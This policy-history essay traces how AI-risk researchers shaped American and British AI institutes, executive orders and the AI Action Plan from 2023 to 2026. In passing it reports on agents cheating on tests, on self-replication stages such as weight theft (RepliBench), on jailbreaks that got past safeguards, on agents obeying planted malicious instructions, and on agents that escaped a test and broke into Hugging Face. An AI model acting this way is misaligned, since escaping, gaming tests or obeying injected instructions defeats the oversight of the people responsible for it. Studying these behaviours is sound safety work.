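In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's had drafted letters together about Nvidia's dealings with China. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill and got no reply. Even if the fellow did help, many Republicans already wanted tighter chip controls, so Banks could have found the idea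 and a drafter elsewhere.

The clearest claim that a fellow made a difference comes from outside AI. Zwetsloot said that a fellow at the Department of Health and Human Services helped run the free Covid test and mask programme from a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. The fellow may not have changed the policy, but the job might have stayed empty without outside money.

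On this evidence, RAND looks more influential than the Horizon fellows, because reporters could connect its staff to specific parts of the executive order. The difference may partly reflect visibility, since outsiders are more likely to notice a famous think tank sending drafts to the White House than a junior aide making edits. RAND's advisers also had seniority and former colleagues in the White House, which most fellows lacked, though some may now be gaining them.

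### What survived the revocation

A RAND paper of April 2024 warned that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its federal reporting duties.

Some of the 2023 order's aims returned in a looser form in June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order. The new order encourages companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier outline had suggested 90 days. EY reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had announced similar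 voluntary agreements with several developers a month before the order.

Trump's order explicitly rules out licensing and advance approval. Yet Trump, who was hostile to Biden's order, came to want an early look at new models. This suggests that the models' growing abilities would have led any administration to want one, whoever was advising it, though they did not lead Trump's to make the reports compulsory.

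In May 2025 Trump separately told his science office to revise or replace the gene-synthesis screening framework that had grown out of Biden's order. California adopted the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in September 2025 in SB 53, a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

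## The British and American AI safety institutes

RAND's advisers and Horizon's fellows worked on documents that other people signed. In early November 2023, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, which gave researchers from the same networks organisations of their own. Both institutes drew some of their staff from AI-risk groups and AI companies, and within fifteen months both answered to a new government.

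The clearest sign of whether the researchers had influence of their own should be what happened to work on loss of control after new politicians took office. Loss of control is the danger that people could no longer oversee or correct an advanced AI system. In 2023 mainly the AI-risk community worried about it, whereas almost any security agency might have wanted to know whether AI could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

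### How Sunak's taskforce turned to safety

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to spend. Its purpose was largely industrial. Ministers wanted Britain to be able to build its own general-purpose models of this kind, and they wanted businesses to adopt them.

Within two months the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was presenting the taskforce as a safety project. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". On 12 June he told London Tech Week that the taskforce would do safety research and that the three companies had promised early or priority access to their models. Six days later he named Ian Hogarth as its chair.

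Hogarth was a technology investor. In April he had argued in a *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, that companies were racing towards a technology they did not understand. He had invested in Anthropic, and he promised to give up his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models.

The order of events suggests that Sunak selected Hogarth for his views. Sunak had changed the taskforce's purpose before Hogarth took the job, and Hogarth's views were already public. Hogarth's essay may have helped to change Sunak's mind, but so may the three chief executives, or Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, who left Google at the start of May and began warning about the technology. Sunak also comes close to the official in Haas's theory who turns to experts because he does not understand a problem. In March his government had published a white paper that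 proposed no new AI law.

Hogarth had more say over who joined. In his first progress report, in September 2023, he said the team had 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI and named an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, and Paul Christiano, an American researcher on AI risk. A deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also sat on the board, so the security services did not need the AI-risk community to represent them. The table lists the main appointments in both countries.

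| | Earlier work | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investor | Chair of the British taskforce, 2023 |
| Yarin Gal | Professor of machine learning at Oxford | The taskforce's research director, 2023 |
| Jade Leung | Governance work at OpenAI; helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI | Joined the taskforce in 2023; later the British institute's chief technology officer |
| Geoffrey Irving | Safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Research director of the British institute, later chief scientist |
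| Elizabeth Kelly | Economic adviser in the Biden White House | First director of the American institute, 2024 to 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | Safety research at OpenAI; founder of the Alignment Research Center | Head of AI safety at the American institute, from 2024 |
| Collin Burns | Research at OpenAI and Anthropic | Chosen as American director in April 2026 and removed within days |
| Chris Fall | Energy Department; the research nonprofit MITRE | American director, April to July 2026 |
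| Arvind Raman | Dean of engineering at Purdue University | Acting American director from July 2026, while running the parent agency |

British critics objected to these networks early. In *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, published in Politico in September 2023, Laurie Clarke reported on links between the government's advisers and effective altruism, the movement that also shaped Open Philanthropy's giving. Before Sunak's AI summit at Bletchley Park that November, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter calling the event a missed opportunity. They complained that it left out the workers and communities AI was already affecting. Sunak used the summit to turn the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

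### Christiano and the staff at NIST

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, put the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which specialises in measurement and technical standards. She chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi, who was already at NIST, as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly had worked on parts of Biden's executive order on AI. Two months later Raimondo added five more people, including Christiano as head of AI safety, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

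Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC tested whether an early version could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found that it could not do so effectively. ARC's testing team became one of the British taskforce's first partners, so people who knew each other brought much of the early practice of testing for loss of control to both governments.

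In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, wrote the paper *AI safety via debate*. In 2024 Irving was directing research at the British institute, Christiano was head of AI safety at the American one, and Amodei ran Anthropic, whose models both institutes tested. Christiano, like Matheny, had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and he gave up the seat when he joined the government.

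In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was public, Sharon Goldman reported in VentureBeat that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over it. Her anonymous sources said that Raimondo was pushing the appointment through and that Christiano's ties to effective altruism could compromise the institute's objectivity. Leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties had already written to NIST in December 2023, reportedly because of a plan to fund research at RAND. They were concerned about how NIST would choose whom to fund, and complained that much AI safety research had not been peer reviewed.

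The objection to Christiano is hard to judge because the evidence is anonymous testimony about work he had not yet started. His association with a movement does not make a test wrong, and other people can rerun a test. But his opinions would matter in deciding which dangers to test for. In 2023 he had said on a podcast that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die.

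Raimondo may have hired him for those opinions or for his experience testing models. It would have been hard to find someone with that experience who didn't share the opinions, because almost nobody outside this network had tried to measure whether a model could escape human control. If she had turned him down, her next candidate would quite likely have been someone who had worked with him.

### Britain keeps the researchers and changes the name

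Labour won the British election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. This went further than Sunak had, but the government had not introduced a bill to create those rules by the end of 2025.

In February 2025 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI. He also said its work would not change. The announcement came days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, so it looked like a gesture to the new American administration, which disliked talk of safety.

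Kyle's claim that the work would not change was mostly true, especially for the work on loss of control. The table starts with the four priorities the British institute published when it opened in November 2023.

| British priority, November 2023 | British institute, 2025 | American centre, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous uses, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons | Kept, with criminal misuse added | Kept |
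| Loss of control | Kept and enlarged | Not among the stated priorities, though some related research continued |
| Effects on society | Narrowed. Research on persuasion continued, and bias was excluded | Mostly absent |
| Security of the AI systems themselves | Kept | Kept, with attention to hidden weaknesses in foreign models |
| No equivalent | No equivalent | Competition with China, American adoption of AI, and resistance to foreign regulation |

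The institute's 2025 research agenda included programmes on autonomous systems, alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and control (limiting the harm a misaligned system can do). That July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers, with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the backers.

One of the institute's tests, *RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025), breaks self-replication into stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, stealing a copy of the model's own weights, and keeping the copy running, and covers them with 20 families of tasks. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but the score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only about 6.7% of them would score 50%. The institute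 concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

The best sign of Irving's influence is the institute's work on debate, the subject of the 2018 paper on which he was lead author. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. A judge who could not find the flaw in an expert's argument might still recognise it when an opponent points it out, which would let people supervise systems that know more than they do. In 2025 Irving and three colleagues at the British institute published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which set out what a developer would have to prove to rely on the method. Many researchers worried about loss of control, but few had built a research programme on debate, and a different chief scientist would probably have had the institute work on something else.

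That is influence over a research programme, which is much smaller than influence over policy. Ministers may not have known or cared which method the alignment team preferred.

The wider agenda's survival after Sunak left office is better evidence. Labour renamed the institute and publicly disowned its work on bias, but kept the work on loss of control, which it could have ended as easily. Leung and Irving were still at the institute, and Leung became the prime minister's adviser on AI in 2025. Labour may have kept the work because the institute's experts defended it, or because ministers already thought that the most powerful models needed watching, as their manifesto implied. Minutes or drafts showing who argued for what at the time of the renaming could settle this, but the government has not published any.

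Critics had feared that attention to catastrophe would crowd out the ordinary harms of AI. That is roughly what happened in Britain, although a minister made the decision to exclude bias, and the network's researchers had never asked him to.

### From safety institute to CAISI

Kelly left in February 2025, within weeks of Trump's inauguration, and later joined Anthropic. In March, Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a new cooperation agreement. NIST had dropped references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from it and asked the partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

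Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In the same statement he promised that the centre would keep commercial AI secure to national security standards, so he was keeping the tests that a security official would want. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre more work.

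By March 2026 the new priorities were explicit. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Loss of control is not on the list. The centre's current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, limits its national security testing to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and tells it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. (The government changed the name again in the autumn of 2026, after Trump took to calling AI "super intelligence".)

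The word "demonstrable" matters because loss of control was still a forecast when the AI-risk researchers joined the government. A centre that studies only demonstrable risks can put off studying loss of control until it happens. The centre has not dropped the subject altogether. One post on its research blog is about AI agents that cheat on their tests by finding a way to pass without doing the task. Such cheating makes performance harder to measure, and it is also a small example of a system pursuing something its developers did not intend.

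The American centre differs from the British institute partly because it has less money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. NIST's rules also allow it to employ only US citizens, although many specialists in the field are foreign.

### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI, but he was gone within days. He had most recently worked at Anthropic. Earlier, at OpenAI, he had studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which was also Christiano's line of research.

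Accounts of Burns's removal differ. The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to Mitchell, Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when the department picked Chris Fall instead, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that he left less than a week after taking office.

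The Post's explanation is plausible, because Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". But Burns's career was public knowledge, and Commerce presumably chose him partly because of it. If the White House found out only afterwards, it and Commerce were barely communicating. Around the same time, Lutnick invited the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. A senior Commerce official described the invitation to The Information, as reported in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

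The White House apparently rejected Burns because of his former employer, an unusual basis for selection, and nobody has reported that it asked what he planned to do in the job.

Fall came from outside the AI-risk network. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. But within two months he was dealing with Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on the company's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fall was behind the talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks.

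Other offices were making many of the decisions. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) includes the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among the people who mattered that June. Bessent had worried about what Mythos could do to banks and had clashed with Cairncross. In July, when the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, it named the Commerce Department as a participant but left out CAISI.

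Fall resigned that month. The government did not say why. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, became acting head of the centre as well.

Burns and Fall held the same post under the same secretary, but neither stayed long enough to allow a useful comparison between an insider from the network and an outsider. NIST had also published the centre's focus areas in March, before the department appointed either man, so neither was responsible for them.

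According to the Associated Press, the centre still had no permanent director in early November 2026, and NIST still had an acting head. It is less clear who leads the centre in practice. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with Commerce. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Cairncross lost his job in November, and MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became acting national cyber director.

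Critics of the move fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. Its defenders think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both are possible, and the extra attention and money would matter to a centre with a small budget and no director of its own.

### What the tests changed

Both institutes have depended on AI companies for access to their models. Sunak announced at Bletchley that leading developers had agreed to government testing before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had yet to give the British institute pre-release access. Neither institute can stop a release on its own authority, and the British one said from the start that it was not a regulator.

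The British institute published its first results in May 2024, on five unnamed models. All five remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Some could answer chemistry and biology questions at the level of someone with a doctorate. They solved simple hacking exercises but failed harder ones.

That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1. They tested both models on biology, hacking and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards, which the American testers got round in most cases. The institutes published their report on Claude on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, so the public could not have used it to object before the release.

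After the renamings, the two institutes' publications diverged. The British institute continued to report general trends. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. It also found that the institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

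CAISI's best-known reports have been about Chinese models. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it chose as a reference. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, twelve times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted. The institute had run similar tests under Kelly, but Lutnick's department now used the results to argue that American AI was better. CAISI later assessed two more Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports.

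The companies provide the best evidence that the tests changed anything. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT agent. Combined with another technique, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic wrote the same month that the British institute had found a jailbreak so general that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. Both companies had a reason to advertise their cooperation, but they also admitted faults that outsiders would not otherwise have known about.

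The institutes have made some products safer, but it is much harder to find a release that either stopped or a binding rule that either produced. The American restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 come closest. The press reported that Fall took part in the negotiations, but not that his centre's tests prompted the restrictions. Britain's promised law would have been the obvious way to turn its institute's findings into rules.

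### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors published the most direct study of the network behind these appointments, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and the risk of human extinction have merged into an "AI safety epistemic community".

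Haas was mostly interested in what such communities do once officials consult them, whereas Ahmed and her co-authors look at how this one recruits and what it counts as knowledge. They examine its online forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its safety research, and its prize competitions. In their account, these four activities reinforce one another. A forecast that dangerous AI is near makes a career in safety seem urgent, career advisers direct people towards jobs and grants, and the newcomers produce more research and forecasts, which they discuss on the same forums. Members then move into companies, universities and policy organisations, where they keep influencing the debate.

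That is a good description of a personnel pipeline before it reaches government, and it fits Christiano, Leung and Irving well. It also helps explain why there were so few candidates when two governments suddenly wanted testers, since the community had been training people for a job that hardly existed. The study does not try to show that the community changed any government decision.

Other work suggests that the community Ahmed and her co-authors describe is only part of the AI safety field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI safety for everyone*, reviewed several hundred papers and found a great deal of practical research on problems with existing systems, such as unreliability and vulnerability to attack. Much of this research was little influenced by fears of extinction. The institutes' staff also had mixed backgrounds. Tabassi came from NIST itself and Kelly from economic policy.

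In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a common complaint about the community, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The finding is reassuring about the public but has less bearing on an institute, which must decide what a fixed number of staff work on.

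### Would the same agenda have come anyway?

By 2026 the Trump administration, which had removed the network's people, was beginning to share some of the network's concerns. In May Axios reported in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that the White House's hands-off approach was "breaking down" as models grew more powerful. In September, after reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". Scott Kupor, vice chair of Trump's new AI task force, said in October that the government would not simply wait for companies to say they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

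All of this could have happened without Christiano or Burns. The growing power of the models is enough to explain the tests for cyberattacks and weapons, and that part of the agenda survived in both countries. The same growth in power probably also lay behind Trump's order of June 2026. Other countries' safety institutes, set up in 2024, are weaker evidence for this view than they appear, because governments such as Japan's were following the British and American example.

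Advances in AI cannot fully explain how the two countries treated loss of control. Both faced the same models from the same companies, yet in 2025 Britain was paying for research on it while the United States had left it off its list. Politics alone could explain the American omission, since Trump's officials were hostile to the whole vocabulary of safety. The institute's first director also left at about the same time as the politicians, which makes the effects of politics and personnel hard to separate. Britain's senior researchers stayed through a change of politicians, so the British case is more informative, and it favours the view that personnel mattered.

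When a government starts testing also matters. Britain had been measuring self-replication for two years before reports of runaway agents became news in 2026. At that time, the American centre had an acting director and had stopped publishing without explanation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make the centre a permanent part of NIST. That would prevent the next commerce secretary from closing it, but the secretary could still decide what it tests.

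## Think-tank staff in the second Trump administration

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, people with very different views took over the jobs Biden's AI advisers had held. CAISI kept losing directors, but the White House made most of the important decisions about AI.

| Post | Under Biden | 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's main AI adviser | Ben Buchanan, from CSET | David Sacks, a technology investor | Jay Clayton, a lawyer and the director of national intelligence |
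| Director of the White House science office | Arati Prabhakar, an engineer who had run a military research agency | Michael Kratsios, a former technology executive | Kratsios |
| NSC senior director for technology | Tarun Chhabra, from CSET | David Feith, until April | None, because Trump closed the directorate |

Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. Kratsios had worked for the investor Peter Thiel, served as chief technology officer in Trump's first term, and then joined the AI company Scale. Sriram Krishnan, who advised on AI in Kratsios's office, had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

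Some staff also came from think tanks. MeriTalk reported that Dean Ball, who joined the science office in April 2025, came from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. The America First Policy Institute, which veterans of Trump's first term founded in 2021, sent several people to the cabinet, including Brooke Rollins and Linda McMahon. Its role in AI policy is less clear. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that Trump's allies had worked with the institute on a draft order to cut AI regulation and start "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. The institute said the draft was not its official position.

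Republicans promised in their platform of the same month to repeal Biden's order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day back in office, so the advisers who took office in 2025 can't be credited with the repeal.

The administration also tested for agreement more openly than McNamara or Biden's officials seem to have done. In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a Statecraft interview from the summer of 2025, Ball said the White House personnel office wanted to know whether candidates could predict the president's position on an issue they had never discussed with him, such as AI liability law, and defend the prediction convincingly. Every administration checks for loyalty, as Ball pointed out. But an official who passes this test can carry out the president's wishes without instructions, so it's difficult to tell the official's ideas from the president's.

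### How Ball drafted the AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025 Trump gave Kratsios, Sacks and his national security adviser 180 days to write an AI Action Plan, with American dominance in AI as its goal. In February the science office asked the public what the plan should contain, with comments due by 15 March, a month before Ball arrived. The office received more than 10,000 comments, and Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CSET among the respondents.

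Ball controlled the draft for most of the process. He told Statecraft that by late April his text was already about 75% the same as the version the White House published on 23 July. He had then been in the job for roughly two weeks, too short a time to research energy, chips, defence procurement and scientific data, but he said he had done most of his research for the plan before he joined. His colleagues had also had the comments for a month and may have started an outline.

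Departments then asked for changes, and Ball decided between those that conflicted. He sent each department only the passages that concerned it, because he feared that a complete draft would leak and that everyone would then object to every part. As a result, he had roughly 20 to 40 separate negotiations instead of one. He also used AI to predict what a department would say before asking it. The other White House offices saw the whole plan about a month before publication.

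Ball had unusual freedom for someone in his position. The science office had 25 or 30 people when he left, compared with about 150 under Biden, according to figures former staff gave him. In late May Marco Rubio, who was running both the NSC and the State Department, reorganised the NSC, and its unfinished work on AI passed to Ball by default.

Nobody has published the drafts, so this account relies on Ball, who worked on the plan and was proud of it. Some of his account is believable because it is unflattering. He said that his office had no formal power, that he barely got to work with the intelligence agencies, and that parts of the plan were vague because he had run out of time.

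### Which provisions point to Ball

On his last day in office, Ball said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* that he had been a fairly narrow specialist before he joined the White House (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). He had written about liability, transparency, AI in science, and manufacturing. The table compares his known views with some of the plan's recommendations.

| Action Plan, July 2025 | Ball's view | Other likely sources | Whom it points to |
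|---|---|---|---|
| Find and remove federal rules that slow AI down | Wary of heavy regulation | Trump's deregulation order of 31 January 2025 | His superiors |
| Keep AI funding from states with burdensome rules, but respect "prudent" state laws | Opposed a blanket ban on state AI laws in December 2024 | Republicans in Congress who wanted a ban | His superiors for the penalty, perhaps Ball for the exception |
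| Buy only AI without political bias for government | Entered AI policy partly because of this worry | Trump's campaign and his January order | Both |
| Build better scientific data sets | Had written about AI and science | The ordinary business of a science office | Ball or his colleagues |
| Put less weight on federal land for data centres | Thought land was not what held construction back | Republicans who disliked building on public land | Ball |
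| Explore ways to check where exported chips are | Did not know whether it was feasible | Proposals in Congress and from think tanks | Others |

The plan's provision on state laws seems to combine two positions. It directs the government to withhold AI funding from states with burdensome regulations, but also not to interfere with their right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation" (ETO AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Earlier that month, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Ball had told reporters the previous December that such a ban was bad policy and would fail politically. He later said the plan's provision targeted the most heavily regulatory bills and not, for example, state laws on deepfakes.

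Trump wanted to go further than the plan. When he launched it, he called for a federal law to override the states, and Ball insisted that this was the president's own view, not a speechwriter's. In December 2025, four months after Ball left, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The exception for prudent laws may have depended on Ball being there to defend it. Or Trump may have lost patience with Congress, in which case Ball's presence would have made no difference.

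Ball and Trump already agreed on political bias. Alan Rozenshtein, one of the podcast's hosts, told Ball that the order against "woke AI", which Trump signed with the plan, read as if two people had written it. The opening sharply attacked diversity programmes and critical race theory, while the rest calmly set out principles for unbiased AI. Ball said this was true in some ways, but that the discussions had been careful throughout. The order covered only AI that the government buys, which was much less than people had expected when word of it leaked. The subject plainly came from Trump, but the restraint could have come from Ball or from a lawyer who knew what a president can order.

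Federal land policy is the best candidate for a decision that Ball made himself. Biden had issued a long order about building data centres on federal land. IFP wanted the government to attach cybersecurity conditions to the leases, and Ball objected that a later government could add whatever conditions it liked. He told Statecraft that he had wanted to turn the volume down and that it was now at the right level, "which is 10%." But in September, four weeks after he left, the Energy Department asked companies to propose data centres at the Idaho National Laboratory and to include a security plan.

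The public comments helped Ball most on the subjects he knew least about. He found some very useful on electricity for data centres, which he then studied closely in office, but the plan's section on the grid stayed general because the ideas were not ready. Dairy farmers' groups also sent comments, and Ball wanted a section on agriculture, but he dropped it because he had too few proposals he was sure of.

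The plan left out Ball's more distinctive ideas. He had helped to devise SB 813, a California bill under which private bodies would certify AI developers, who would then get some protection from lawsuits. In October 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had urged AI companies to disclose more about their most advanced models. Ball said the plan left out nothing he had cared about deeply and pushed for, so presumably he didn't push for these ideas. The plan was limited to what agencies could do with their existing powers and budgets, and a liability scheme would have needed a new law.

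Ball concluded that the White House was a bad place to develop policy. "You have to come in with ideas fully baked," he told Statecraft. If he is right, a president's choice of staff matters a great deal, because the people hired will write down what they already think. Biden's chip analysts are a partial exception, since they worked out much of their policy in office, but they took more than a year and Ball had three months.

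Ball left on 11 August 2025, nineteen days after the plan came out. Lynne Parker, a senior official in the same office, left that week too, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*. Ball thought he would be only a B-plus manager of the plan's implementation and wanted to try out ideas in public without getting fired. He returned to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank he had worked with before. In July 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead a new team that would help the company's leaders shape policy on advanced AI, according to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*.

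### Mythos and the order of June 2026

The administration spent 2025 opposing AI regulation. In October Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

On 26 March 2026 Sacks said he was stepping down as AI czar because he had used up his time as a special government employee, a status that allows 130 days of work in a year. That may not have been the whole reason, since earlier that month he had publicly urged Trump to get out of the war with Iran, but neither explanation involves AI oversight. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, and nobody replaced him as AI czar for six months.

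In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. By early May, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026), the White House was discussing government review of new models before release. One early draft would have made the review compulsory.

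Trump cancelled the signing of the order on 21 May, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he would not let anything "get in the way of that lead." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that for several days people thought Sacks and Elon Musk had successfully lobbied to kill the order. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, senior advisers and cabinet officials met on 1 June and helped push a new version through. Trump signed it the next day.

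This was Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary 30-day review of new models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains that the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify, and that agencies help choose which outside partners get early access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use that discretion against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. The White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

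In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. The government still had not published the framework specifying which models were covered. The administration's order expressly ruled out licences, but if Conner is right, it created something close to the ones Alstott and Matheny had wanted in 2023.

Krishnan announced his departure within days of the signing. He left at the end of June to start an outside AI policy institution, according to Constantin's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (2026).

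### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More incidents followed, and in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for the industry to control its pace. Trump largely dismissed the warnings. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence.

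The companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor what their models can do, work with independent auditors, and create an independent committee to supervise the teams. No law enforces the promises, which Trump called "morally binding". The Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) that the companies later met with the government and agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and to convene the committee by 31 January 2027.

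The accord is a voluntary version of a proposal that Ball and Buchanan made together in the *New York Times* in May, when they asked Congress to require outside audits of AI companies' safety claims. Ball had advised Trump and Buchanan had advised Biden. Buchanan was by then an outside adviser to Anthropic, and Ball was about to join OpenAI. Their agreement shows that the idea of audits had spread beyond one party or network, but the White House may not have taken it from them, because Amodei had also called for outside evaluators.

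On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which would coordinate the government's work on AI. Clayton had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and had been director of national intelligence for two months. He had helped set up a cybersecurity practice at his law firm, according to Financial Express's *Who is Jay Clayton?*, but he had no background in the technology industry.

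He had already publicly rejected calls for a pause in September, arguing that other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Trump agreed with him on this before choosing him, much as Sunak had with Hogarth, although Hogarth favoured more caution.

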